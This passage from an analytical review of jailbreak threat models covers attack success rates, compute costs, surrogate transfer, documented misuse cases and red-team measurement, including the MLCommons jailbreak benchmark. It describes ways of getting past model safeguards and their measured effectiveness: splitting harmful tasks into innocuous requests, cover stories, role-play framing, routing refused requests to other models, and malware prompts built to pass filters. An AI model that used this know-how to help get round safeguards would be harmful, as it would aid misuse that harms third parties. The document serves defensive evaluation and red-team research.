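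That method may not hold at much larger budgets. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tried 10,000 random variants of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models and found that attack failures fell faster than any fixed power of the budget. Even so, under stricter judging, none of the 10,000 variants succeeded for up to 43 of the 400 requests.

Biroli also distinguishes between sending new variants of a prompt and resending the same one. At first, resending works about as well as sending a new variant, but every reply to a given variant has the same chance of success, so the returns soon diminish. The fitted values put this point at about two replies for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Most of these experiments added noise inside the model, which nobody can do through a chat window, but a check with typed changes showed the same pattern.

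### Rates per attempt can mislead defenders

A defender who measures only single attempts can easily rank two defences wrongly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences of Gemma 2 9B by sending one fixed prompt for each of 100 goals, 100 times over:

| Defence | Single attempts stopped | Goals lost, by the simple formula | Goals actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
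| The target assesses the request as part of its answer | 99.8% | 18 | 12 |
| A separate guard model, Llama Guard 3 | 95.6% | 99 | 10 |

The guard lets through over 20 times as many attempts as the self-assessing target, but the attacker achieves slightly fewer goals against it. The guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so its mistakes are concentrated on a few goals. The self-assessing target's decision is partly random each time, so a persistent attacker has 100 chances to get a wrong one.

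Zhang and colleagues also found a fault in their own earlier tests. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a target whose random word choice was switched off, so the apparently large sample was one attempt repeated 100 times.

Repetition also magnifies a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of useless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report a success on about 63% of goals after 100 useless attempts at each. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests unchanged, the success rate was 100% with a check for refusal phrases and 50% with a language model as judge. They put it at 42% after reading the replies informally. Even the lowest figure shows that a single refusal doesn't prove a model will always refuse. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues sent plain requests 100 times each to Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded on 52 of 100 goals.

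### Counting the computing

Submissions are only one kind of effort, and attacks that make the same number of them can need very different amounts of computing. *Risk Under Pressure*, the paper that applies the work factor to language models, counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums and multiplications that a computer performs. Passing text through a model takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

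operations, where tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model reads or writes. For each step of an attack, the paper adds up the operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model that writes the prompts. GCG is far more expensive than the others, because every step runs 128 candidate strings through the target and also computes gradients.

The paper then plots the share of goals achieved against the average computing spent per goal, for budgets of up to ten steps. It calls the result a risk-compute curve. The point at which the curve reaches 50% is the compute to 50% risk, which counts as infinite if the attack never gets that far. These are the figures for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), with the share of goals achieved within ten steps in brackets:

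| Target | GCG | Rewriting by an attacker model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

The paper concludes that size protects a model well against GCG and poorly against templates. The success rates support this, but the compute figures are weaker evidence than they look. GCG's computing rose twentyfold while the model grew about fifteenfold, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model. The template figures include a judge with 8 billion parameters, which by the paper's formula accounts for nearly all the computing in an attack on the smallest target. An attacker who reads the replies himself doesn't need the judge. Without this fixed amount, the template attack's computing would probably have grown much more steeply than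 from 8 to 23.

More safety training did not always increase the computing an attack needed. In the Tulu 3 family, reaching 50% risk with templates took 52 TFLOPs after the first stage of training on example answers, but 26 after two further stages. In a Qwen model with extra safety training, the computing needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment took the most, and cybercrime, the aim of Hossain and colleagues' attacker, took the least.

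One experiment in the paper closely resembles this threat model. GCG strings tuned on a surrogate were sent to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target. They succeeded on 15% of the goals in HarmBench and 6% of those in JailbreakBench, a similar test set. The paper's description of its models gives the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO, but its results, captions and appendix all give Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is much more likely to be correct. If so, the surrogate was one-sixteenth the size of the target, and the 15% is weak evidence of what a good surrogate could do.

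### An earlier attempt at common terms

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, had already proposed comparing single-turn attacks by the computing they use. Their threat model also limits how unnatural a prompt may look. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens appears in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. A prompt exceeds this limit if the pairs in any run of eight tokens are too rare on average. They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

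The limit stopped the strongest attack, a random search for effective strings, completely until they adapted the attack to it. The adapted version succeeded on 82% of goals on average across ten open models, compared with 89% for the original without the limit. They also tried replacing their word-pair count with a filter that uses the target model itself to judge how natural a prompt looks. These are the results for 50 goals on Llama 2 7B, with the time that a machine doing ten trillion operations a second would need per goal:

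| Filter | Success rate | Typical computing per goal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,000 TFLOPs | About 1 hour |
| Word pairs | 62% | 52,000 TFLOPs | About 1½ hours |
| The target model's own estimate | 62% | 234,000 TFLOPs | 6½ hours |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the last filter gives a false sense of security, because it increases the computing an attack needs without making attacks fail more often. *Risk Under Pressure* argues nearly the opposite, that increasing the computing needed could protect a model as effectively as making attacks fail. But an increase from one hour to six and a half makes little difference to an attacker who has set aside three weeks.

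Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts no operations for an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak online. Two of the attacks they tested begin with prompts or strings that somebody prepared earlier, and the totals leave out that work. They argue that ready-made prompts have limited value because developers are likely to train newer models to resist them. This is reasonable for famous prompts, but much less so for one that a seller has shown to only a few buyers. The same omission helps explain why templates appear to take so little effort in *Risk Under Pressure*, whose formula leaves out the work of inventing them.

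### Two budgets with different prices

Adding all the computing together combines the attacker's private budget for offline work with his visible budget for submissions. He can run a trillion operations on his own machine for almost nothing, but running them on the target may lose him his account.

Offline preparation takes little computing, even by a hobbyist's standards. *Risk Under Pressure* took 3 to 10 hours to run GCG on 200 goals with a single data-centre graphics card, or at most three minutes per goal. The same card could repeat the longest of these runs 50 times in three weeks.

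The attacker hopes this computing will raise p, his chance of success per submission. If preparation raises p from 2% to 20%, then by the simple formula he needs about 7 submissions instead of 80 for the same overall chance of success. If he is blind, his chance rises from 2% to 20%.

More computing does not keep raising p, however. When *Risk Under Pressure* sent strings tuned on the surrogate to Qwen3-8B, success rose over the first few tuning steps and then levelled off. The experiment stopped at ten steps and probably used a tiny surrogate, so a better one might well raise that limit. But past some point the attacker is learning only about his surrogate, and he can't find out how the target differs without sending it something.

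A provider can cap an attacker's submissions but not his computing. *ContextualJailbreak* tested how much a cap would help on four open models, using an attack that develops its prompts over successive attempts. Ten attempts per goal were enough to achieve every goal on Qwen3-8B and 96% of them on Llama 3.1 70B, and allowing 20 added little. The paper concludes that a cap can protect stronger models considerably but does almost nothing for weak ones, because the attack succeeds before reaching the cap.

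## Do real misusers behave like this?

Hossain and colleagues claim that this threat model reflects the dominant real-world risk, but they cite no incidents to support it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now regularly publish accounts of the misuse they discover, and hardly any of the misusers they describe fit this threat model.

### Reasons to study a single exchange

Most people can reach a commercial model only by sending it text, so a threat model that grants nothing more covers nearly every possible misuser. The published cases support this. Spies, criminals and weapons engineers sent prompts like any other customer, and none of the cases below required access to a closed model's weights. But many of these people had connected the model to tools, so one instruction could start hours of work on other people's computers.

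Luo and Han call the narrow setting the most actionable basis for advice on defences. They argue soundly that attacks that work in this setting also work in looser ones, but the same isn't true of defences. A defence that stops every single-prompt attack may still fail against someone who holds a long conversation or spreads a task over many requests. A high attack success rate in this setting therefore means that a provider is vulnerable in looser settings too, while a low rate is reassuring only about this setting.

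Hossain and colleagues leave out conversation and memory, which makes a failure easier to trace to its cause. But their experiment can miss a harmful project spread over several prompts, because a model can respond acceptably to each one and still help someone cause serious harm.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. Brown and colleagues open their paper with the questions he had asked ChatGPT beforehand, which were about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He never asked how to build a bomb, so he needed no jailbreak. A search engine could probably have answered the same questions.

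Brown and colleagues' other example comes from OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. People applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, tasks that thousands of honest applicants also ask for help with.

The most detailed recent collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Several of the groups in it divided their work so that no single part revealed their purpose. An Iranian developer of phishing pages and spying software first made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when he split the work into smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, hiding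 its purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Claude blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. A Russian buyer who wanted to get around European export controls asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each unremarkable.

Other people responded to refusals by using a different model. One platform gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developer programmed it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. He also wrote a test that failed if any such request reached Claude, so his engineering effort on these topics went into avoiding Claude rather than bypassing its safeguards.

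The closest match to the threat model is HONESTCUE, experimental malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group analyses in the February issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The malware sends a fixed prompt to Gemini, receives code and runs it. This takes one prompt and one reply, and nobody is present to reword the request if Gemini refuses, so the developer has good reason to get the wording right in advance. Google found many versions with small changes between them. But it also judged that the prompt would probably not look malicious on its own, so the developer may not have needed to disguise it. The developer could also have tested the prompt on Gemini itself, in which case the preparation was not blind.

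Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a second example, an Android program called PROMPTSPY. It also carries a fixed prompt, which gives Gemini a harmless role to get past its safety filters. The program then sends Gemini descriptions of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The attacker prepared the prompt in advance, but the attack depends on repeated replies from Gemini.

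Here are these cases beside some others from the same publications:

| Case | Exchanges | Signs of preparation | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas bomber | Several | None reported | Facts that were easy to find |
| False job applicants | Many | None reported | Letters and interview answers |
| Iranian spyware developer | Many, in small sessions | Work divided into innocuous requests | Programming and testing |
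| Yemeni rocket group | Many, in separate sessions | Purpose hidden, work divided | Guidance software |
| Russian buyer | Many | Cover story for the purchases | Supplier research and paperwork |
| Virology platform | Many, from dozens of users | Sensitive requests sent to other models | Programming and editing |
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | Daily use | Reused templates, planning mostly offline | Scripts, posts and staff contracts |
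| Fake news in Bangladesh | Fixed batches, from 29 accounts | A program that sent the requests | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Fake dating profiles | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Standing instructions written in advance | Conversation as more than 4,700 invented people |
| HONESTCUE | One each time it asks for code | Fixed prompt, many versions | A piece of program code |
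| PROMPTSPY | Repeated | Fixed prompt | Control of the victim's phone |

Preparation is common in these cases, but it mostly means planning the project or writing instructions for reuse. The dating business shows how effective reusable instructions can be. Its system prompt read like that of an ordinary companion app, nothing in the conversations revealed the fraud, and Claude stayed in character in virtually every exchange that Anthropic sampled. But the operator wrote the system prompt himself, which the attacker in this threat model can't do.

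None of the cases includes evidence that anyone tuned a disguised request on a local surrogate before sending it to a guarded model. The disguises that Google quotes are simple cover stories that take a minute to write. A Chinese state-backed group told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a tool, and *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary of Google's findings from November 2025, mentions people who posed as students in a hacking contest.

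In the clearest example of systematic searching, an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal that reasoning. Most failed. The lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. It had enough accounts to experiment on Claude directly, so it didn't need a surrogate model to guess how Claude would respond.

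Many misusers don't need a jailbreak. Google says that their most common uses are the same as everyone else's, research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes people fitting AI into work they already did, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. OpenAI also found more of them using several models. For example, a Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. This is preparation on one model for use on another, although OpenAI could see all of the preparation.

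### Who gets caught

These collections are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and that they aren't typical. It also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it had found them through its automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the set leaves out anyone who got past both.

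The blind attacker is especially likely to be missing from a provider's report. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance of noticing any one harmful exchange, independently of the others. It will notice about 1% of the people who send one harmful prompt and almost everyone who sends a thousand. If there were a hundred people of the first kind for every one of the second, the provider would on average catch one of each, and the two kinds would look equally common in its report.

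The real bias is probably stronger. The man with the phishing emails spent three weeks making his message look harmless, so he is less likely to be noticed than a careless user. He also leaves no series of refusals. Even if a reviewer later reads his one conversation, it may look like an odd request from a new customer, with nothing to connect it to a crime.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the provider's filters. Google discovered HONESTCUE from samples of the malware. Outside investigators of Russian influence operations told Anthropic about the radio propaganda. Google also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped them. Google didn't think the model was Gemini and didn't name another. That code could have come from a prepared prompt, a month of conversation, or a local model with no safeguards.

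Some attackers probably rehearse prompts privately, because attackers rehearse so much else. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had AI agents keep rebuilding its malware until security products no longer detected it. Another group, in China, tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the products it meant to attack. Someone used to working this way could easily see the value of testing a prompt on a downloaded guard model. One Chinese weapons researcher was running a local model alongside Claude, although Anthropic doesn't say that he used it to test prompts.

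So the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about whether such attackers exist. It is better evidence about large, damaging operations, which are hard to hide and take more than one reply. A single reply might supply a phishing email or a missing fact, but the Yemeni group could not have got its guidance software, or its explanation of the failed test, from one reply.

### One disguised question or several innocent ones?

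Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests is common in the documented cases, and Brown and colleagues tested how well it works. They used their 50 difficult biology questions and allowed each attack twelve calls to the target per question. Three of the attacks disguised the whole question in a single prompt, one built up to it over a conversation, and two versions of another split the task into innocuous parts. The figures are the share of questions answered correctly:

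| Target | Direct question | Single-turn attacks | Conversation | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 1.3–18.7% | 13.0% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 27.3–46.7% | 20.7% | 41.6–46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 32.7–56.7% | 53.3% | 52.0–68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 42.0–70.7% | 65.3% | 68.4–74.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 62.7–67.3% | 52.7% | 52.8–65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0–88.7% | 86.0% | 79.3–82.0% |
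| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.0–84.7% | 86.1% | 81.2–82.0% |

On GPT-5, splitting did far better than anything else. The best single-turn attack did worse than guessing because refusals counted as wrong answers. Guessing would get about 25% right if the questions have four options. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single-turn attacks did slightly better than both versions of splitting.

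The difference seems to depend on how often the target refuses. GPT-5 answered 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the innocuous parts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42.0%. A strict model can recognise a dangerous question even when it is disguised, but the innocuous parts contain far fewer signs of danger.

Splitting can make the answer worse, though, because the target never receives the whole problem and the attacker's much weaker local model has to put the final answer together. A disguised question that gets through lets the target apply all its knowledge to the problem at once. Brown and colleagues tested this on WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 would answer, and found that splitting them gave worse results than simply asking. Splitting is therefore useful when refusals are the main obstacle. If newer models keep getting better at refusing disguised requests, more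 misusers will probably switch to splitting.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-turn attacker. Two of the three single-turn attacks used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to write their prompts, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger local model would have written better ones. Brown and colleagues also had to adapt these attacks, which were designed for open-ended requests, to multiple-choice questions. On the other hand, a budget of twelve calls allows retries, so a truly blind attacker would do worse than the table suggests. The test also had only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

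Splitting also exposes a gap in the definition of a single-turn attack. Each part can go to the target in a fresh conversation, so every exchange is single-turn in the strict sense. What doesn't fit is the test for success, which at least one reply has to pass by itself. In a split task, the attacker's local model W combines the replies, and he succeeds if

Judge(W(y₁, …, y_B), P) = true.

Several replies together may fulfil P, the harmful request, even if no single reply does. A provider that examined exchanges with GPT-5 one at a time could record no successful attacks while an attacker got half of his answers. To detect this, the provider would have to judge requests together, across sessions.

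### Other attacks that the threat model leaves out

Leaving out long conversations seems to matter less, at least in this test. Building up to the question over several turns gave the best result on only one of the seven targets, o3-mini, and by less than two points. But twelve calls make a short conversation. One researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so he used the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave him mainly clerical help.

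The omission of agents is more serious. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic describes, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, for instance, had agents collect login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A prepared prompt could start such a job, and if the agent then continued alone, the attack would still fit a broad reading of "one prompt and one reply". In the documented cases, though, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and often gave further instructions.

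An attacker can also plant instructions in material that somebody else's model will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. One Russian-speaking criminal used it to steal passwords and keys from an AI company's automated testing system. He was stealing from the people who ran the model, whereas the attacker in this threat model wants a harmful answer for himself. Luo and Han limit their study to direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker.

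Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, which might let an attacker weaken its refusals so that he no longer needs a clever prompt. Training another model on the hosted model's answers has a similar result, since it copies the abilities but, as Anthropic points out, not the safeguards. This takes a great many queries. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one such campaign by Alibaba.

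### Detection and cost

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that academic research on attacks allows the attacker too much and the defender too little. Papers typically skip the reconnaissance, when the attacker has to find out how the system works without being caught. The defender can improve the model but can't watch for suspicious customers, slow them down or ban them. As a result, a defence has to be almost perfect to seem worth publishing.

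Eykholt and colleagues illustrate this with a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who needs to know a large share of the hospital's weekly access log, about 24,700 entries in the more modest version of the attack. They estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see 140 entries.

They also measured how conspicuous reconnaissance can be. A standard black-box attack on an image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average, even though the classifier had been trained to resist attacks. When they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, the same attack succeeded in only 13 trials. An attacker could avoid detection by mixing in enough harmless queries, but he had to guess how many past queries the detector checked, and the extra queries took time and money.

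This criticism is strong when applied to an attacker who adjusts his prompts to the target's replies, but much weaker when applied to the blind attacker. Eykholt and colleagues concede that if someone arrives with a finished adversarial input, the model itself has to withstand it, but they add that producing the input usually takes many queries to the target. This is less true of language models than of the systems they studied, because anyone can download a good surrogate and query it privately instead. But the results on transfer showed that a surrogate is an imperfect guide, so the attacker may still have to send some queries to the target, where the provider can see them.

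Their criticism of how papers treat the defender applies to Hossain and colleagues, whose defender has fixed safeguards and takes no action against accounts. Leaving out action against accounts hardly matters if the attacker needs only one successful message, since a ban would come too late, but it does matter if he needs to send another, perhaps because the first reply was wrong or because he has another job next week.

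Real misusers also have less reason to prepare elaborately, because crude methods take little effort and someone who fails can often try again. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a working detector for phishing websites. The study found only small traces of adversarial inputs, and none made with published attack methods. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

Chatbot misusers can also make it easy to keep trying. The Bangladeshi propagandist went through 29 accounts. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. After Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts, its operator was back within days. People like these lose little when they lose an account, and getting a new one may be more worthwhile than spending three weeks drafting in private.

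Some misusers can also pay others to do the preparation. Google describes Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to run its own AI model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A service like this can spread the cost of developing a jailbreak over all its customers, although their combined traffic gives model providers more to notice.

Private preparation makes most sense for someone who must avoid being noticed even once, such as an employee using a company account, a person whose account is in his own name, or a programmer whose malware has to get a usable answer without anyone there to step in. The task must also be one that a single reply can complete and that no local model does well enough. This rules out phishing emails, which local models can already write well enough.

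## How should a red team test against this attacker?

A provider can't learn much from its logs about an attacker who prepares in private. It can instead employ a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and have them prepare as he would. The team's results can then give several different success rates, depending on how they are calculated.

### Counting successes

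Suppose a red team has four harmful goals and makes three attempts at each. In this table, 1 is a success and 0 is a failure:

| Goal | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luo and Han distinguish several success rates. The average rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, here 3 out of 12, or 25%. The any-success rate is the share of goals that at least one attempt achieves, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. If I(g, n) is the result of attempt n at goal g, with G goals and N attempts at each, then

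average rate = Σ I(g, n) / (G × N), summed over all attempts, and

any-success rate = Σ maxₙ I(g, n) / G, summed over the goals.

The ensemble rate counts a goal as achieved if any of several variants of an attack works. The variants might be the same request in several languages, for example. If the three attempts in the table were three variants, the ensemble rate would also be 50%, but the extra successes would come from varying the attack rather than repeating it.

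Luo and Han's own measure in CASCADE combines repeats and variants under a fixed budget of submissions per goal. With a budget of 36, an attack with one wording gets 36 tries, while an attack with 12 wordings gets three tries with each, so an attack can't look better just because it comes in more versions. The budgets differ between classes of attack, so the comparison is fair only within a class.

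The average success rate suits the blind attacker because it estimates the chance that a single submission works. But the team has to choose its prompt before it sees any of the target's replies. If it sends 19 prepared prompts and reports only the best result, it has described an attacker who makes 19 submissions. For an attacker who can make several, a better measure is how often he succeeds within the number of submissions he is allowed.

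*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule, under which a prompt counts only if it succeeds every time. Under that rule, the success rate in the table above is 0%. In the paper's experiments with four attacks on five open models, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when success required ten agreeing verdicts from the judge instead of a single verdict. But the drop disappeared when the randomness in the judge's answers was switched off, so it came from the judge and doesn't show whether the target would comply again. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts. A red team that wants to know how reliable a prompt is should send it to the target repeatedly and judge each new reply.

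### Comparing two success rates

A threat model should specify what quantity a success rate estimates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison between two rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

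Some jailbreak papers compare attacks that were given different numbers of tries. One study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. For its own method, the study collected 392 replies per goal, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and judged only that reply. For GCG, it collected one reply per goal. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

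Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice set high. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about as many tries. The best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an any-success rate for a new attack show that it beats repeated plain requests. An attacker using a chat window usually can't change the randomness setting, so he would probably do worse than 83%. The red team can account for this by running the plain requests under the same conditions as its attacks.

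Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two equally vulnerable targets. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will be, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that α is 50% for both targets and the judge is right about 80% of each target's replies. If its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one target and 76% and 16% on the other, it will report 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The team should therefore check the judge separately on each target, and on each kind of attack.

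A trivial scoring error can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first scored 250 replies from each model with a list of refusal phrases, which gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the content of the replies instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals that Llama 3.1 had written with curly ones. Counting those as refusals would lower its rate to about 21%. The language model's judgments may also be inaccurate, since a preliminary human check found much less harm.

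A red team should also check that its goals are actually harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such prompts has not failed, but the success rate will count its answers as successful attacks.

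### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark to deal with several of these problems. It sends each harmful request to a system twice, once in plain form and once in disguise, and applies the same judging rules to both replies. The resilience gap is

share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to disguised requests.

A gap of 10 points means the disguises raised the rate of unsafe replies by 10 points. A negative gap means the system gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

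The benchmark covers eight open-weight systems, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Its 264 seed prompts, the plain requests that the attacks transform, cover eleven hazards. To select them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. Among these, they favoured prompts that most systems had answered safely, because an attack can't do much damage to safeguards that have already failed. Two reviewers then picked 24 per hazard. The team implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because the automated judge couldn't handle it.

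A reply counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives specific help with it. These are the results across all eight systems:

| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain | Unsafe replies, disguised | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 points |
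| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 points |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
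| All | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

The gap was widest for the requests that systems refused most reliably in plain form. However, the plain figures come from few replies. The 1.56% for violent crimes, for example, is three unsafe replies out of 192 (24 prompts on each of eight systems).

Role-play and template attacks had the highest success rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct commands to ignore the rules had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The man with the phishing emails spends his time on framing, which is one of the more promising approaches.

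#### Small systems and negative gaps

The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the other five must average about zero, so the overall gap comes almost entirely from the smaller ones. Two details make the 21 points uncertain. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, helped generate prompts for one attack and choose the settings for all the attacks, which may have inflated its gap. The benchmark also classes Gemma 4 31B as large, although the benchmark's stated limit for smaller systems is 31 billion parameters. Moving that model to the smaller group would reduce the group's average to 16 points at most.

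Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps of Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. These systems may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have recognised the disguises as jailbreaks and refused because of the form and not the content. The judge may have failed to understand an encoded reply and marked it as safe, or the systems may be robust. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right, but the explanations have different consequences for an attacker who prepares. If a system only recognises well-known disguises, he needs a new one. If it couldn't follow a complicated prompt, he needs a simpler one. If the judge missed real successes, the system is easier to attack than the results suggest.

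The judge's errors also limit what the figures can show. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels on 859 replies, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe replies that often in the benchmark, it would have reported at least 37.9% unsafe replies even for a perfectly safe system. It actually reported 11.08% and 18.65%, so the replies in the check were probably much harder to judge, and the error rates from the check can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank systems.

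#### Why the attacks are secret

Maple and colleagues describe the kinds of attack they used but withhold the prompts, templates, code and settings, keeping the full records for authorised auditors. One reason is that publication could help misusers, particularly against open-weight models, whose developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The other is that developers could train their systems on the published prompts, which would raise the systems' scores without making them any safer.

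Secrecy probably protects the benchmark more than it hinders this attacker. The benchmark uses only known attacks, so he can find the general ideas himself, but he loses a tested, ready-made collection and the knowledge of which settings worked best.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

The benchmark includes a little offline preparation. For each attack, the team tried various settings on about 15 other prompts and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. But it applied the same attack to every system. An attacker who has chosen a target can prepare for its safeguards, which may include training on the same disguises that a fixed test uses.

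Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how misleading fixed tests can be. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and designed or adjusted an attack for each one. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled an automated judge. In a competition with more than 500 entrants, people succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where human and automated attacks could be compared, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human entrants together succeeded in all of them.

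The 12 original evaluations mostly used existing attack prompts or general-purpose attack programs. A defence can do very well on such a test because its designers built it with the same examples in mind. The test shows that old attacks no longer work, which is useful but only weak evidence that a new one would fail.

These results don't show that a blind attacker would also succeed 90% of the time. The automated attacks improved their prompts by trial and error against the defended systems, and the searches against detectors also received the detectors' scores. Many of the 12 defences were also designed to stop indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The blind attacker can adapt only to what he knows about a defence in advance. One result suggests how much such knowledge can help. Against a defence that relies on a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details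 of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details.

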